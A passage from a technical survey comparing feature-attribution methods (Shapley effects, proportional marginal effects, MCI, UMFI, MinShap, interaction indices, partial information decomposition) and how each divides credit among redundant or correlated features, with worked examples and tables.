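Engineers face a similar problem in sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the uncertainty in each input of a simulation contributes to uncertainty in its output. Shapley effects divide the output's variance among the inputs, with v(S) equal to the share of the variance that the inputs in S explain. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, found that an unused input gets credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses, as in regression. According to *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023), later authors named this "Shapley's joke", or the correlation distortion.

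Some statisticians require an importance measure to give zero importance to any predictor whose coefficient is zero, which is called the exclusion property. Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition has this property because it weights the orders unequally, while Lindeman, Merenda and Gold's average over orders does not. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) extended Feldman's idea from linear regression to other models.

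Their method removes inputs one at a time. Let w(S) be the share of the variance that the model loses when the inputs in S are absent and all others are present. An order of removal gets a weight proportional to

1 / [w(first removed) × w(first two removed) × … × w(all removed)].

An order has a large weight if the early losses are small, so inputs that the others can replace tend to go first and get little credit. With two inputs, the shares are simply proportional to their leave-one-out importance:

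share of input 1 = w(1) / [w(1) + w(2)].

For a linear model whose inputs have variance 1, w(1) is proportional to β₁²(1 − ρ²) and w(2) to β₂²(1 − ρ²). The correlation cancels, and the inputs divide the variance in the ratio β₁² to β₂². The table compares the two methods at ρ = 0.9, using Herin and colleagues' formulas for the models with three inputs:

| Model | Correlated inputs | Shapley effects | Proportional marginal effects |
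| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, with x₂ unused | x₁, x₂ | 0.60, 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ | x₁, x₂ | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| x₁ + x₂, with x₃ unused | x₁, x₃ | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ | x₂, x₃ | 0.01, 0.57, 0.42 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |

In the last row, x₃ has a tenth of x₂'s coefficient but gets 42% of the variance under the Shapley rule and 1% under the proportional rule. Like interventional Shapley values, the proportional rule gives unused inputs no credit, but it has the advantage of not running the model on impossible combinations of inputs. However, it explains the output's variance over a whole distribution. It doesn't carry over directly to single predictions, because its weights require that adding a feature never lower a coalition's value.

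Herin and colleagues also tried the proportional rule on a model of a robot arm with four segments, whose lengths and angles they made strongly dependent. Both methods ranked the first segment's length highest, with 35% of the variance under Shapley and 48% under the proportional rule. The four angles got similar Shapley effects, from 6% to 10%, while their proportional effects ranged from 5% to 15%. The proportional ranking is more decisive, as Herin and colleagues say, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, and the test had no independent measure of which angle mattered most. Foucault and colleagues compared both measures on eight factors that affect radiation doses in children's CT scans, and describe them as complementary.

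The proportional rule gives up the additivity axiom. Suppose a game with two features is worth 4, and leaving out the first lowers the value by 1 while leaving out the second lowers it by 3. Their shares are then 1 and 3. In a second game, worth 10, leaving out either feature lowers the value by 1, so each gets 5. In the sum of the games, the reductions are 2 and 4 and the total is 14. The rule then gives shares of about 4.7 and 9.3, whereas adding the shares from the separate games gives 6 and 8. Asymmetric Shapley values remain additive because the user fixes their weights in advance, while the proportional rule's weights depend on the game.

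When features are near-copies, the proportional shares are sensitive to small estimation errors. In the model 2x₁ + 3x₂ with a correlation of 0.99, leaving out x₁ leaves only 0.3% of the variance unexplained, and leaving out x₂ leaves 0.7%. Overestimating the first figure by 0.2 percentage points would raise x₁'s share from 31% to 42%.

With exact copies, both losses are zero and the two-input formula becomes 0/0. Herin and colleagues exclude such copies from their definition of an unused input, but give an extended formula for games with zero values, which assigns each copy 1/2. The credit can therefore change abruptly when a near copy becomes exact. Suppose a model reads a patient's height in centimetres and ignores a separate measurement in inches. If the measurements differ by even a small error, centimetres get 1 and inches get 0. If someone replaces the second measurement with an exact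 conversion of the first, each gets 1/2, although the model hasn't changed. ManifoldShap has the same limitation with exact copies.

### Discounting similar features

A more direct method reduces a feature's credit if a similar feature has already joined the coalition. In *Explaining the Unexplained*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2024) object that Shapley values roughly halve an important feature's share when a close copy is present. Their method, RealExp, multiplies each of a feature's marginal contributions by (1 − s) for every feature that joined earlier, where s is the similarity between the earlier feature and the one joining, from 0 to 1.

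For exact copies, s is 1, so the copy that joins second gets no credit. If either copy alone is enough for an output of 1, each still gets 1/2, because the second would have added nothing even without the correction. The correction can reduce contributions but not increase them, so it can't raise the halved shares that Jiang and colleagues set out to fix.

RealExp's correction can also remove credit without giving it to another feature. If the model outputs 1 only when both copies are present, the first copy adds 0 and the second adds 1, but the correction multiplies that 1 by 0, so both features get zero credit. If the model adds the copies together, the output is 2 but their shares sum to only 1. RealExp therefore gives up efficiency, and the shares no longer have to sum to a fixed total.

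Jiang and colleagues also describe the method with a second formula, which adds a feature's value alone to a weighted sum of its interactions with other features. When there are only two features and they aren't exact copies, the weight is always 1, however similar they are, and the formula reduces to leave-one-out importance. The two formulas therefore generally give different results. Jiang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on images and text, using a score that measures agreement with experts' rankings of image regions. This score doesn't show whether the method divides credit correctly among redundant features, because experts can rank what matters in a picture without knowing which parts the model used.

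## Replacing the average by a maximum or a minimum

The Shapley value and most of its variants average a feature's marginal contributions, and for some purposes an average is the wrong summary. A biologist may want to know which genes carry information about a disease, to study them in the laboratory. A clinic that wants a cheaper test needs to know which measurements it can leave out. If two genes always have the same activity, the biologist wants to find both, but the clinic needs to measure only one.

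Both questions concern the data more than any one model, so the value function here usually measures predictive performance. The value v(S) is how much the best model using only the features in S reduces the expected error, compared with a constant guess. Adding a feature never lowers this value, because the best model can ignore that feature.

Suppose two features are exact copies and either one predicts the outcome perfectly, so every non-empty coalition has value 1. Whichever copy joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, as with smoke and heat in the OR alarm.

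| Rule | First copy | Second copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum contribution | 0 | 0 |

The biologist can use the first row, and the clinic can use the last two. Neither can get an answer directly from the Shapley value of 1/2. An independent feature that accounts for half of the performance also gets 1/2, but it is less informative than either copy, and dropping it lowers performance.

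When no contribution is negative, only a Shapley value of zero is unambiguous. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* that the average is then zero only if the feature helps in no coalition. They developed a significance test for features that an analyst has picked by their Shapley scores. A significant result shows that a feature carries information, but not that a model needs it.

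### The largest contribution

Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, score each feature by its largest marginal contribution to any coalition:

MCI(i) = max over all S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

They derive this score, MCI for short, from three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least its leave-one-out importance.
- Elimination: removing other features from the data never raises a feature's score.
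- Minimalism: the score is the smallest one that satisfies the first two axioms.

Only MCI satisfies all three axioms. Suppose S is the coalition to which feature i contributes most, and every feature outside S except i is deleted. In the reduced data, i's leave-one-out importance equals that largest contribution, so i's score must be at least as high. By the elimination axiom, putting the deleted features back can't lower it. Every score that satisfies the first two axioms is therefore at least the maximum contribution. The maximum itself satisfies them, so it is the smallest such score and the one minimalism requires. Anyone who wants copies to share credit will reject the elimination axiom, because under it a new copy can't lower the original's score.

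An exact copy of a feature creates no new contributions, so adding one leaves every MCI score unchanged. In an example from Catav and colleagues, the features f₁, f₂ and f₃ are independent fair coin flips, the outcome is f₁ AND (f₂ OR f₃), and the value function is the number of bits of information a set of features gives about the outcome. They calculated the Shapley values before and after adding three copies of f₁. The MCI scores below follow from the definition.

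| Score | Each copy of f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value, f₁ recorded once | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value, f₁ recorded four times | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MCI, in both cases | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As in the earlier example of a signal recorded three times, copying sends the most informative feature to the bottom of the Shapley ranking.

Redundancy doesn't always change the ranking, though. In another of their examples, one feature equals the outcome and each of the others has a correlation of 0.5 with it. MCI gives the first feature 1 and each of the others 0.25, however many there are. The first feature's Shapley value shrinks towards zero as features are added. It is about 0.48 with ten features in total and 0.11 with a hundred, but in the second case the others get less than 0.01 each, so the first feature still ranks far above them.

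In an earlier version of the paper, *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) tested the method on data from 571 breast cancer patients. They ranked 50 genes by how well they predict which of four types of the disease a patient has. They measured how highly each ranking placed genes with known links to breast cancer, and how much the ranking changed when they added three copies of the top gene.

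| Method | Quality of the top three (1 is best) | Change in the top three after copying (0 is none) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Each gene scored alone | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 | 0.12 |

MCI's stability here follows from its definition, so the last column mainly shows how badly the Shapley ranking can do. Scoring each gene alone did as well as MCI on both measures and takes much less computation. Catav and colleagues infer that the genes in this data set have no significant synergies.

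MCI has an advantage when features are predictive only in combination. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of two fair coin flips. Neither flip predicts anything alone, so scoring each feature separately gives both zero, while MCI gives them one bit each. Adding a copy of the first flip reduces that flip's leave-one-out importance to zero but leaves its MCI score at one bit.

### Stripping out the overlap first

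A maximum can also give a positive score to features that have no real connection to the outcome. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives an example in which smoking causes cancer and makes people chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches, which are unrelated to cancer. A person who chews gum without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, so data on earaches improve a prediction that already uses gum. The MCI score for earaches is therefore positive.

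Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, regard this as a fault. They also object that computing MCI exactly requires training a model for every coalition, and that MCI underrates correlated features that interact, because any coalition that would reveal the interaction also contains the information the features share.

Their alternative, UMFI, replaces the search over coalitions with one comparison per feature. To score feature i, they first strip from every other feature whatever it shares with i, for instance by subtracting the part that a linear regression on i predicts. They then measure how much i adds to the altered features:

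UMFI(i) = v(altered features with i) − v(altered features).

An exact copy of i becomes a constant, so it can't lower i's score. Both features in the pair at the start of this section would get 1, as they do from the maximum. For Gaussian data without accidental cancellations, Janssen and colleagues prove that redundant columns don't change the other features' scores. They also prove that a feature's score is positive only if it affects the outcome, the outcome affects it, or the two share a cause.

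One of their simulations has the same structure as the earache example. A hidden variable S nearly determines the outcome, and the data include x₂, which is unrelated to S, and x₃ = x₂ + S. MCI gave more than half of the total importance to x₂ and its cause x₁, while UMFI gave them almost none. This counts against MCI only if the aim is to find features causally related to the outcome. Subtracting x₂ from x₃ yields S exactly, so x₂ is useful for prediction.

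They also returned to the breast cancer genes and shuffled the values of 40 of the 50, so that those 40 carried no information. A method classified a gene correctly if its median score was positive for one of the ten known genes or exactly zero for a shuffled one. MCI got 20% right, because it gave every gene a positive score. UMFI got 98% right when it used linear regression to remove dependence and 82% when it used another technique. Requiring an exact zero puts a maximum at a disadvantage, because a maximum picks out the contribution that estimation error has inflated most.

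UMFI could score at least 3,000 features in an hour, compared with 19 for exact MCI and 130 for a faster approximation. But its scores varied several times as much between runs. On a hydrology data set with more overlap, neither method of removing dependence fully worked.

### The smallest contribution

In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti instead score a feature by its smallest marginal contribution, to find the features that a model can do without. The score works for this purpose if a feature that adds nothing to a coalition S also adds nothing to any larger coalition that contains S, a condition they call null monotonicity. Under this condition, nonzero contributions may still rise or fall as the coalition grows.

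Under this condition, they prove that the minimum is zero exactly when leave-one-out importance is zero. If the minimum is zero, the feature adds nothing to some coalition S. The set of all other features contains S, so the feature adds nothing to that set either, and its leave-one-out importance is zero. Conversely, leave-one-out importance is one of the contributions, so if it is zero and no contribution is negative, the minimum is zero.

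The main example is a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y. X₁ has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. The value of a coalition of features is the variance of Y that it explains, which is 3 for all the features together.

| Order of joining | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
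| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once X₃ is known, the other two features add no information about Y, so the minimum keeps only X₃. All three Shapley values are positive, and a reader can't tell from X₂'s value of 5/6 that X₂ is dispensable. The maximum equals what each feature explains alone, and UMFI gives the same scores here.

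If the minimum is zero exactly when leave-one-out importance is zero, the reason to compute the minimum must be statistical. An estimate of leave-one-out importance can be positive by chance even when the true value is zero. MinShap samples many orders, trains a new model each time it adds a feature, and keeps a feature only if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. A redundant feature adds nothing in any order that places it after the features that make it redundant. If eight features matter, at least one in nine orders does this, so the chance that 50 random orders include no such order is at most 0.3%.

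Useful features must also pass in every order. If a useful feature has a 99% chance of passing in any one order, and the results are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing in all 50. Zheng and Raskutti therefore also offer looser tests that require a feature to pass in only most of the orders.

Null monotonicity can fail. When the outcome is the XOR of two coin flips, each flip adds nothing alone, so both minimums are zero even though prediction requires both flips. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such exact cancellations by assumption, and also assume that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features. The earache example shows that these two assumptions don't guarantee null monotonicity, contrary to their argument. Cancer causes neither earaches nor gum, yet earaches add nothing alone and something once gum is known. If the data also record smoking, the theorem's conclusion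 still holds, because earaches add nothing once smoking is known. If smoking isn't recorded, taking the minimum discards earaches even though predictions get worse without them.

### MinShap against other selection methods

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with the established methods LOCO, GCM and the Lasso. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) estimates leave-one-out importance from prediction errors. GCM (the generalised covariance measure) predicts both a feature and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

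MinShap was compared with LOCO, GCM and the Lasso on simulated data with 3,000 rows and 20 features, of which eight or ten mattered, under four different formulas for the outcome. MinShap was the most accurate. LOCO kept too many useless features, GCM missed useful ones, and the Lasso did reasonably well only on the formula closest to linear. MinShap was also more consistent than LOCO and GCM. The sets it selected in different repetitions overlapped by 78% to 98% on average, depending on the formula, compared with 67% to 74% for LOCO. LOCO and GCM did better with small samples or many useful features. This is to be expected because MinShap requires a feature to pass every test.

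On real data, they compared MinShap with LOCO and GCM. The results with XGBoost as the underlying model were as follows:

| Data set (features) | MinShap: features kept, error | LOCO: features kept, error | GCM: features kept, error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red wine quality (11) | 4, 0.405 | 4, 0.403 | 6, 0.404 |
| California house prices (8) | 4, 0.328 | 7, 0.326 | 7, 0.326 |
| Diabetes progression (10) | 2, 3,455 | 4, 3,311 | 4, 3,228 |

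MinShap never kept more features than the others, and its errors were slightly higher throughout. The gap was clearer with random forests on the house prices. MinShap kept three features and had an error of 0.346, against 0.316 for GCM with seven, a difference of about four standard errors. Dropping only redundant features would not have reduced accuracy this much, so MinShap probably discarded some useful ones.

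### Dropping one copy but not both

Both features in the exact pair score zero. The clinic can drop either copy if it keeps the other, but if it drops every feature that scores zero, it loses all its information. Zheng and Raskutti define the features worth keeping as those with positive leave-one-out importance, and note that this gives the smallest sufficient set only under assumptions that make that set unique. With exact copies, there are two smallest sufficient sets, one containing each copy, and the rule keeps neither copy.

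A procedure that removes one feature at a time keeps one of the two copies if it recomputes the scores after each removal. Once the first copy is gone, the second copy's leave-one-out importance rises from 0 to 1, so it stays. Adding features one at a time also keeps just one copy, because the second adds nothing once the first is in. Which copy is kept may depend on chance or column order, so the selection is not evidence that one copy was more informative than the other.

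Balestra, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data*, combine this idea with Shapley values for data that have no outcome to predict. They define the value of a set as the amount of information its features share with one another, so copies get high scores. One of their two algorithms repeatedly picks the feature with the highest Shapley value, after excluding any that overlap too much with those already picked. The other subtracts the overlap from the Shapley value.

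For example, if the first two of three coin flips always match and the third is independent, their Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 bits. After picking the first flip, the algorithm subtracts the one bit that the second shares with it, which lowers the second's score to −1/2. The third stays at 0, so the algorithm picks it next.

In a simulated data set with three groups of correlated features, the three features with the highest Shapley values all belonged to one group, whereas the algorithm with exclusions chose one feature from each. Balestra and colleagues also compared the subtraction algorithm with seven other methods on five data sets, using the average correlation among the selected features. The subtraction algorithm had the lowest average correlation on three of them. This measure is close to the quantity the algorithm penalises, so the comparison doesn't show whether the selected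 features are useful for a later task.

### Scores that don't add up

Like leave-one-out importance, the maximum and the minimum do not satisfy efficiency. In the chain from X₁ to Y, the maximum scores add up to 6 and the minimum scores to 1, while the features together explain 3. Catav and colleagues prove that maximum scores never add up to less than the total. Minimum scores never add up to more than the total, and leave-one-out scores can add up to more or less.

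These scores therefore can't be read as shares of a prediction or of a model's performance. Harel and colleagues prove that the maximum also can't be averaged across inputs. Suppose a model with two features is an OR alarm for half of the inputs and an AND alarm for the other half. Each feature's largest contribution is 1 for every input, so the average is 1. But if we average the contributions over the inputs before taking the maximum, each feature contributes 1/2 whether it joins first or second, so its largest contribution is 1/2. Its Shapley value is 1/2 by either calculation.

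In an October 2026 experiment, *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a redundant pair's value different methods account for. The paper explains forecasting models by treating each feature's value at each time step as a separate player. The value function is the negative squared forecast error when training averages replace absent values. In the simulated data, two features were equally noisy copies of the signal behind the outcome, and six others were noise. The pair's joint value is the loss in performance when both are removed.

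| Correlation between the two features | Share of joint value credited by Shapley | Share credited by leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

The estimates in the last row varied so much between runs that the two methods are indistinguishable there. A simple case shows why leave-one-out credits highly correlated features with half of their joint value in total, instead of nothing. Suppose the forecast is the average of two exact copies of a signal s, and s is also the outcome. Removing one copy changes the forecast to s/2, with a squared error of s²/4, and removing both gives an error of s². Leave-one-out therefore credits each copy with a quarter of the joint value. Under the Shapley rule, the first copy to join removes three quarters of the error and the second removes the rest. Averaging over the two orders gives each copy half.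 Taking the maximum instead would credit each with three quarters, or 150% in total.

The Shapley result of roughly 100% is not guaranteed, because efficiency fixes only the total over all players. When Zhao and colleagues used whole features rather than single time steps as players, the pair's exact Shapley values summed to 347% of its joint value.

They also ranked the inputs of real forecasting models and deleted them in order, to see which ranking made performance fall fastest. Even on this test, the better ranking depended on what replaced the deleted values. The Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs when the replacements were training averages, but in only 11 when they were predicted from the remaining inputs.

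## Interaction values: telling alternatives from complements

The maximum, the minimum and the Shapley value each give a feature a single number. Interaction values add a number for each pair of features, or for each larger set, which can show whether features overlap or depend on each other. For two features the interaction is

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

The interaction value for smoke and heat is what smoke adds when heat is present minus what it adds when heat is absent. With an all-zero baseline, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the alarm that needs either and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the alarm that needs both. Smoke and heat are complements in the alarm that needs both, because they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

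A feature's main effect is what it adds to the empty coalition. With two features, the main effect plus half the interaction equals the Shapley value:

| | OR alarm | AND alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect of smoke | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of smoke and heat | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of smoke | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |

A negative interaction doesn't always mean that two features overlap. Suppose we explain why the OR alarm is silent in a building with no smoke or heat, using a fire with both as the baseline. Setting only one feature to zero leaves the alarm on, while setting both to zero lowers the output by 1. The interaction is again −1, but the main effects are 0, because silence requires both zeros. Features overlap when their interaction has the opposite sign to their main effects, so overlap can also produce a positive interaction. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*,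 Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) found such cases in a random forest that predicts house prices. When a predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative and the interactions of most influential pairs were positive.

### Three ways to score a pair

With more than two features, the interaction of i and j depends on the coalition T that is already present:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

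The Shapley interaction index averages this over coalitions:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over all T without i and j of [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T).

The Shapley interaction index of features i and j equals i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is always absent. Guillermo Owen proposed this pairwise version in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. For a set S, the weight becomes |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!, and Δ sums the values of T combined with each subset of S, with signs that alternate by subset size.

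The Shapley interaction index keeps each single feature's score at its Shapley value. Those scores already add up to the total, so the interactions come on top of it. Two later indices make the scores of single features and pairs add up to the total together:

- The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, fixes each single feature's score at its main effect. When pairs are the largest sets scored, the pairs absorb all interactions among three or more features.
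- Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) introduced in *Faith-Shap*, chooses the scores that best predict the values of all coalitions. It is Kernel SHAP's regression, with the same weights, plus a column for each pair.

In the beetle example, long wings require the right temperature (A) and at least one of two mutations (B or C):

| Index | A, B, C | A with B | A with C | B with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
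| Shapley interaction | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

All three indices identify the mutations as alternatives and the temperature as a complement to each. They differ in how closely their scores reproduce the values of the partial coalitions. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for single features but off by 1/3 for every pair, while the Faith-Shap scores are off by 1/6 for single features and pairs alike.

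Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. In their model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1, they expect each main effect to be 1 and each pairwise interaction to be c/3. The index gives each pair c/2. Subtracting half of each interaction from the Shapley values, so that main effects and interactions add up to the total, makes each main effect 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but those values don't add up to the total.) Faith-Shap gives the same numbers here, so the objection applies to it too.

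The Shapley-Taylor index can fail in other cases. Tsai and colleagues describe 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. A pair's interaction should therefore be about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The three indices agree on pairs when no larger set interacts, but otherwise even the sign may depend on the choice of index.

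### The functional ANOVA view

Statisticians have a similar decomposition for functions, the functional analysis of variance or functional ANOVA, which dates from 1948. It writes a model as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The term for a set S is the average output with the features in S fixed, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of S. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show that these terms, evaluated at the explained input, are the pure interactions of the game, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its features:

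φᵢ = Σ over all S containing i of f_S(x) / |S|.

Scoring a feature on its own counts only that feature's term, while leave-one-out importance counts the full value of every term that contains the feature. Leave-one-out importance is therefore lower than the feature's score on its own for the OR alarm, whose interaction is negative, and higher for the AND alarm.

The sign of an interaction can stop distinguishing alternatives from complements when the decomposition explains the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. If the features are independent, each interaction term is a variance and can't be negative. For example, if smoke and heat are independent fair coin flips, then smoke, heat and their interaction each contribute 1/16 to the variance for both alarms.

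When features are dependent, the variance terms can be negative for reasons other than redundancy. Using the interventional value function, Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative interaction between latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices, and interpreted it as redundancy. Under that function, suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies with variance 1. In the model x₁ + x₂, each accounts for a variance of 1 and the pair accounts for 4, so the interaction is +2 despite the perfect redundancy. In the model x₁ − x₂, the pair accounts for 0, so the interaction is −2. The negative value for latitude and longitude may therefore mean that their effects partly cancel.

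### Does the sign describe the model or the data?

The interaction also depends on the value function for single predictions. In the earlier example of two fair coins that always match, suppose the model returns the first coin and the input is (1, 1). The interaction is 1/2 − 1/2 − 0 = 0 under the interventional value function and 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2 under the conditional one.

| Model | Interventional interaction | Conditional interaction |
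| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0 | −1/2 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The interventional column shows how the model combines the coins. It distinguishes OR from AND, which the interventional Shapley values could not do because they are 1/4 each for both. The conditional column shows that either coin reveals the output, whichever program computes it. A negative conditional value can therefore come from alternatives in the model or duplicates in the data, and comparing it with the interventional value helps to tell which.

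Correlation can also make features look like complements. For the additive model 2x₁ + 3x₂ with Gaussian features, the interventional interaction is always 0. The conditional interaction at (1, 1) is −5ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it is −4.5 when ρ is 0.9 and +4.5 when ρ is −0.9.

Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that the overlaps in their random forest arose because the features were correlated. But they replaced absent features with their training averages, and with such a baseline an additive model has no interactions, no matter how strongly its inputs are correlated. Correlation could have contributed to the overlaps only by affecting what the forest learned, for example if the forest used one feature in some branches and a near-copy in others.

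### Overlap among three or more features

Pairwise interaction values can miss overlap among three or more features. Suppose an alarm has three sensors and sounds when any two of them are on. When the third sensor is off, the other two are complements and their interaction is +1, but when it is on, they are alternatives and their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair. Each sensor's Shapley value is 1/3, so the Shapley values and pairwise indices are the same as for a model that averages the three sensors. Only the index for all three sensors together differs, at −2 for the alarm and 0 for the average.

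The signs of higher-order interactions are also harder to interpret. If any one of three features is enough, the pure interactions are +1 for each feature alone, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. If all three are required, the triple's interaction is also +1, and every other term is 0. A reader therefore needs the lower-order terms to interpret the triple's sign.

For ten alternatives, all 1,023 non-empty sets have a pure interaction of +1 or −1, even though the rule takes only a few words to state. The pairwise Shapley index is only −1/9, because two alternatives affect each other only if none of the other eight has joined. Duplicates behave the same way under the conditional value function.

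### Separating redundancy from synergy

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, keeps overlap and complementarity as separate quantities. It concerns how much the features reveal about an outcome on average, measured in bits of mutual information. For two features A and B it has four parts, all of them unknown, and three equations:

- Information in A = unique to A + redundant
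- Information in B = unique to B + redundant
- Information in both = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either feature, and synergistic information is available only from the two together. In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) give an example in which the outcome is three independent fair bits. Feature A contains the first bit, the second bit and a scrambled version of the third. Feature B contains the second bit and the key that unscrambles the third. The first bit is therefore unique to A, the second is redundant and the third is synergistic, while B has no unique information about the outcome.

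A alone provides 2 bits, B alone provides 1, and together they provide 3. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 1, and the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The ordinary interaction equals synergy minus redundancy, which cancel here. Each Shapley value is the feature's unique information plus half the redundancy and half the synergy, so it can't separate these parts either.

| Outcome | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value of each feature | Interaction |
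| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fair bit, with both features copies of it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| XOR of two independent fair bits | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND of two independent fair bits | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.189 |

Partial information decomposition gives the same values for an OR gate as for an AND gate, so it is better suited to questions about overlap in data than to questions about whether a model treats two features as alternatives at a particular input.

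Dutta and colleagues use the method to audit decisions when the auditor has no access to the model. In one of their examples, two course scores are identical, an admissions decision uses only the first, and the scores depend partly on a protected attribute. Their interventional measure assigns all the disparity to the first score. Their alternative measure is the information about the protected attribute that a score shares with the decision, and it gives each score the full 0.5 bits. Because it doesn't divide a fixed total, it can flag both copies, but it can't show which one the decision used.

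The main weakness of the method is that three equations don't determine four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of the parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Several of the properties that researchers want are mutually incompatible. Williams and Beer's measure gives one bit of redundancy when the features are independent fair bits and the outcome is the pair of them, which many researchers consider wrong. The number of parts also grows from 4 for two features to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

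*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) avoids some of these problems by dropping the redundancy term. It uses a generalised Shapley value to give each set of features a non-negative share. Two copies of a bit get half a bit each, and the XOR pair gets one bit jointly. This separates copies from complements, but equal single-feature shares no longer show whether the features carry the same or different information.

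### What current algorithms can compute

For an arbitrary model with 25 features, exact interaction values require about 34 million coalition values. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) evaluated every coalition only for models up to that size. Their estimator, ProxySHAP, extends RegressionMSR, which combines boosted trees with error correction, from single features to interactions. It calculates the trees' interactions exactly and optionally applies the correction. Across 54 data sets, it had lower errors than the previous best methods, with both small and large samples.

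The correction becomes less reliable for larger sets of features. For interactions among up to k of n features, the bound on its variance grows like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 features, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. They also tried it when explaining how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored inputs of about 60 to 72 image patches and words. The correction made that calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

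Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features, because most interactions in the fitted trees are exactly zero. Two features interact in a tree only if some path from its root to a leaf uses both. A reported zero may therefore mean only that the fitted trees failed to capture the overlap. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) approximates the model with a tensor network instead of trees, and the number of evaluations grows in proportion to n instead of 2ⁿ. The results are exact for the tensor network, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how well the network approximates it.

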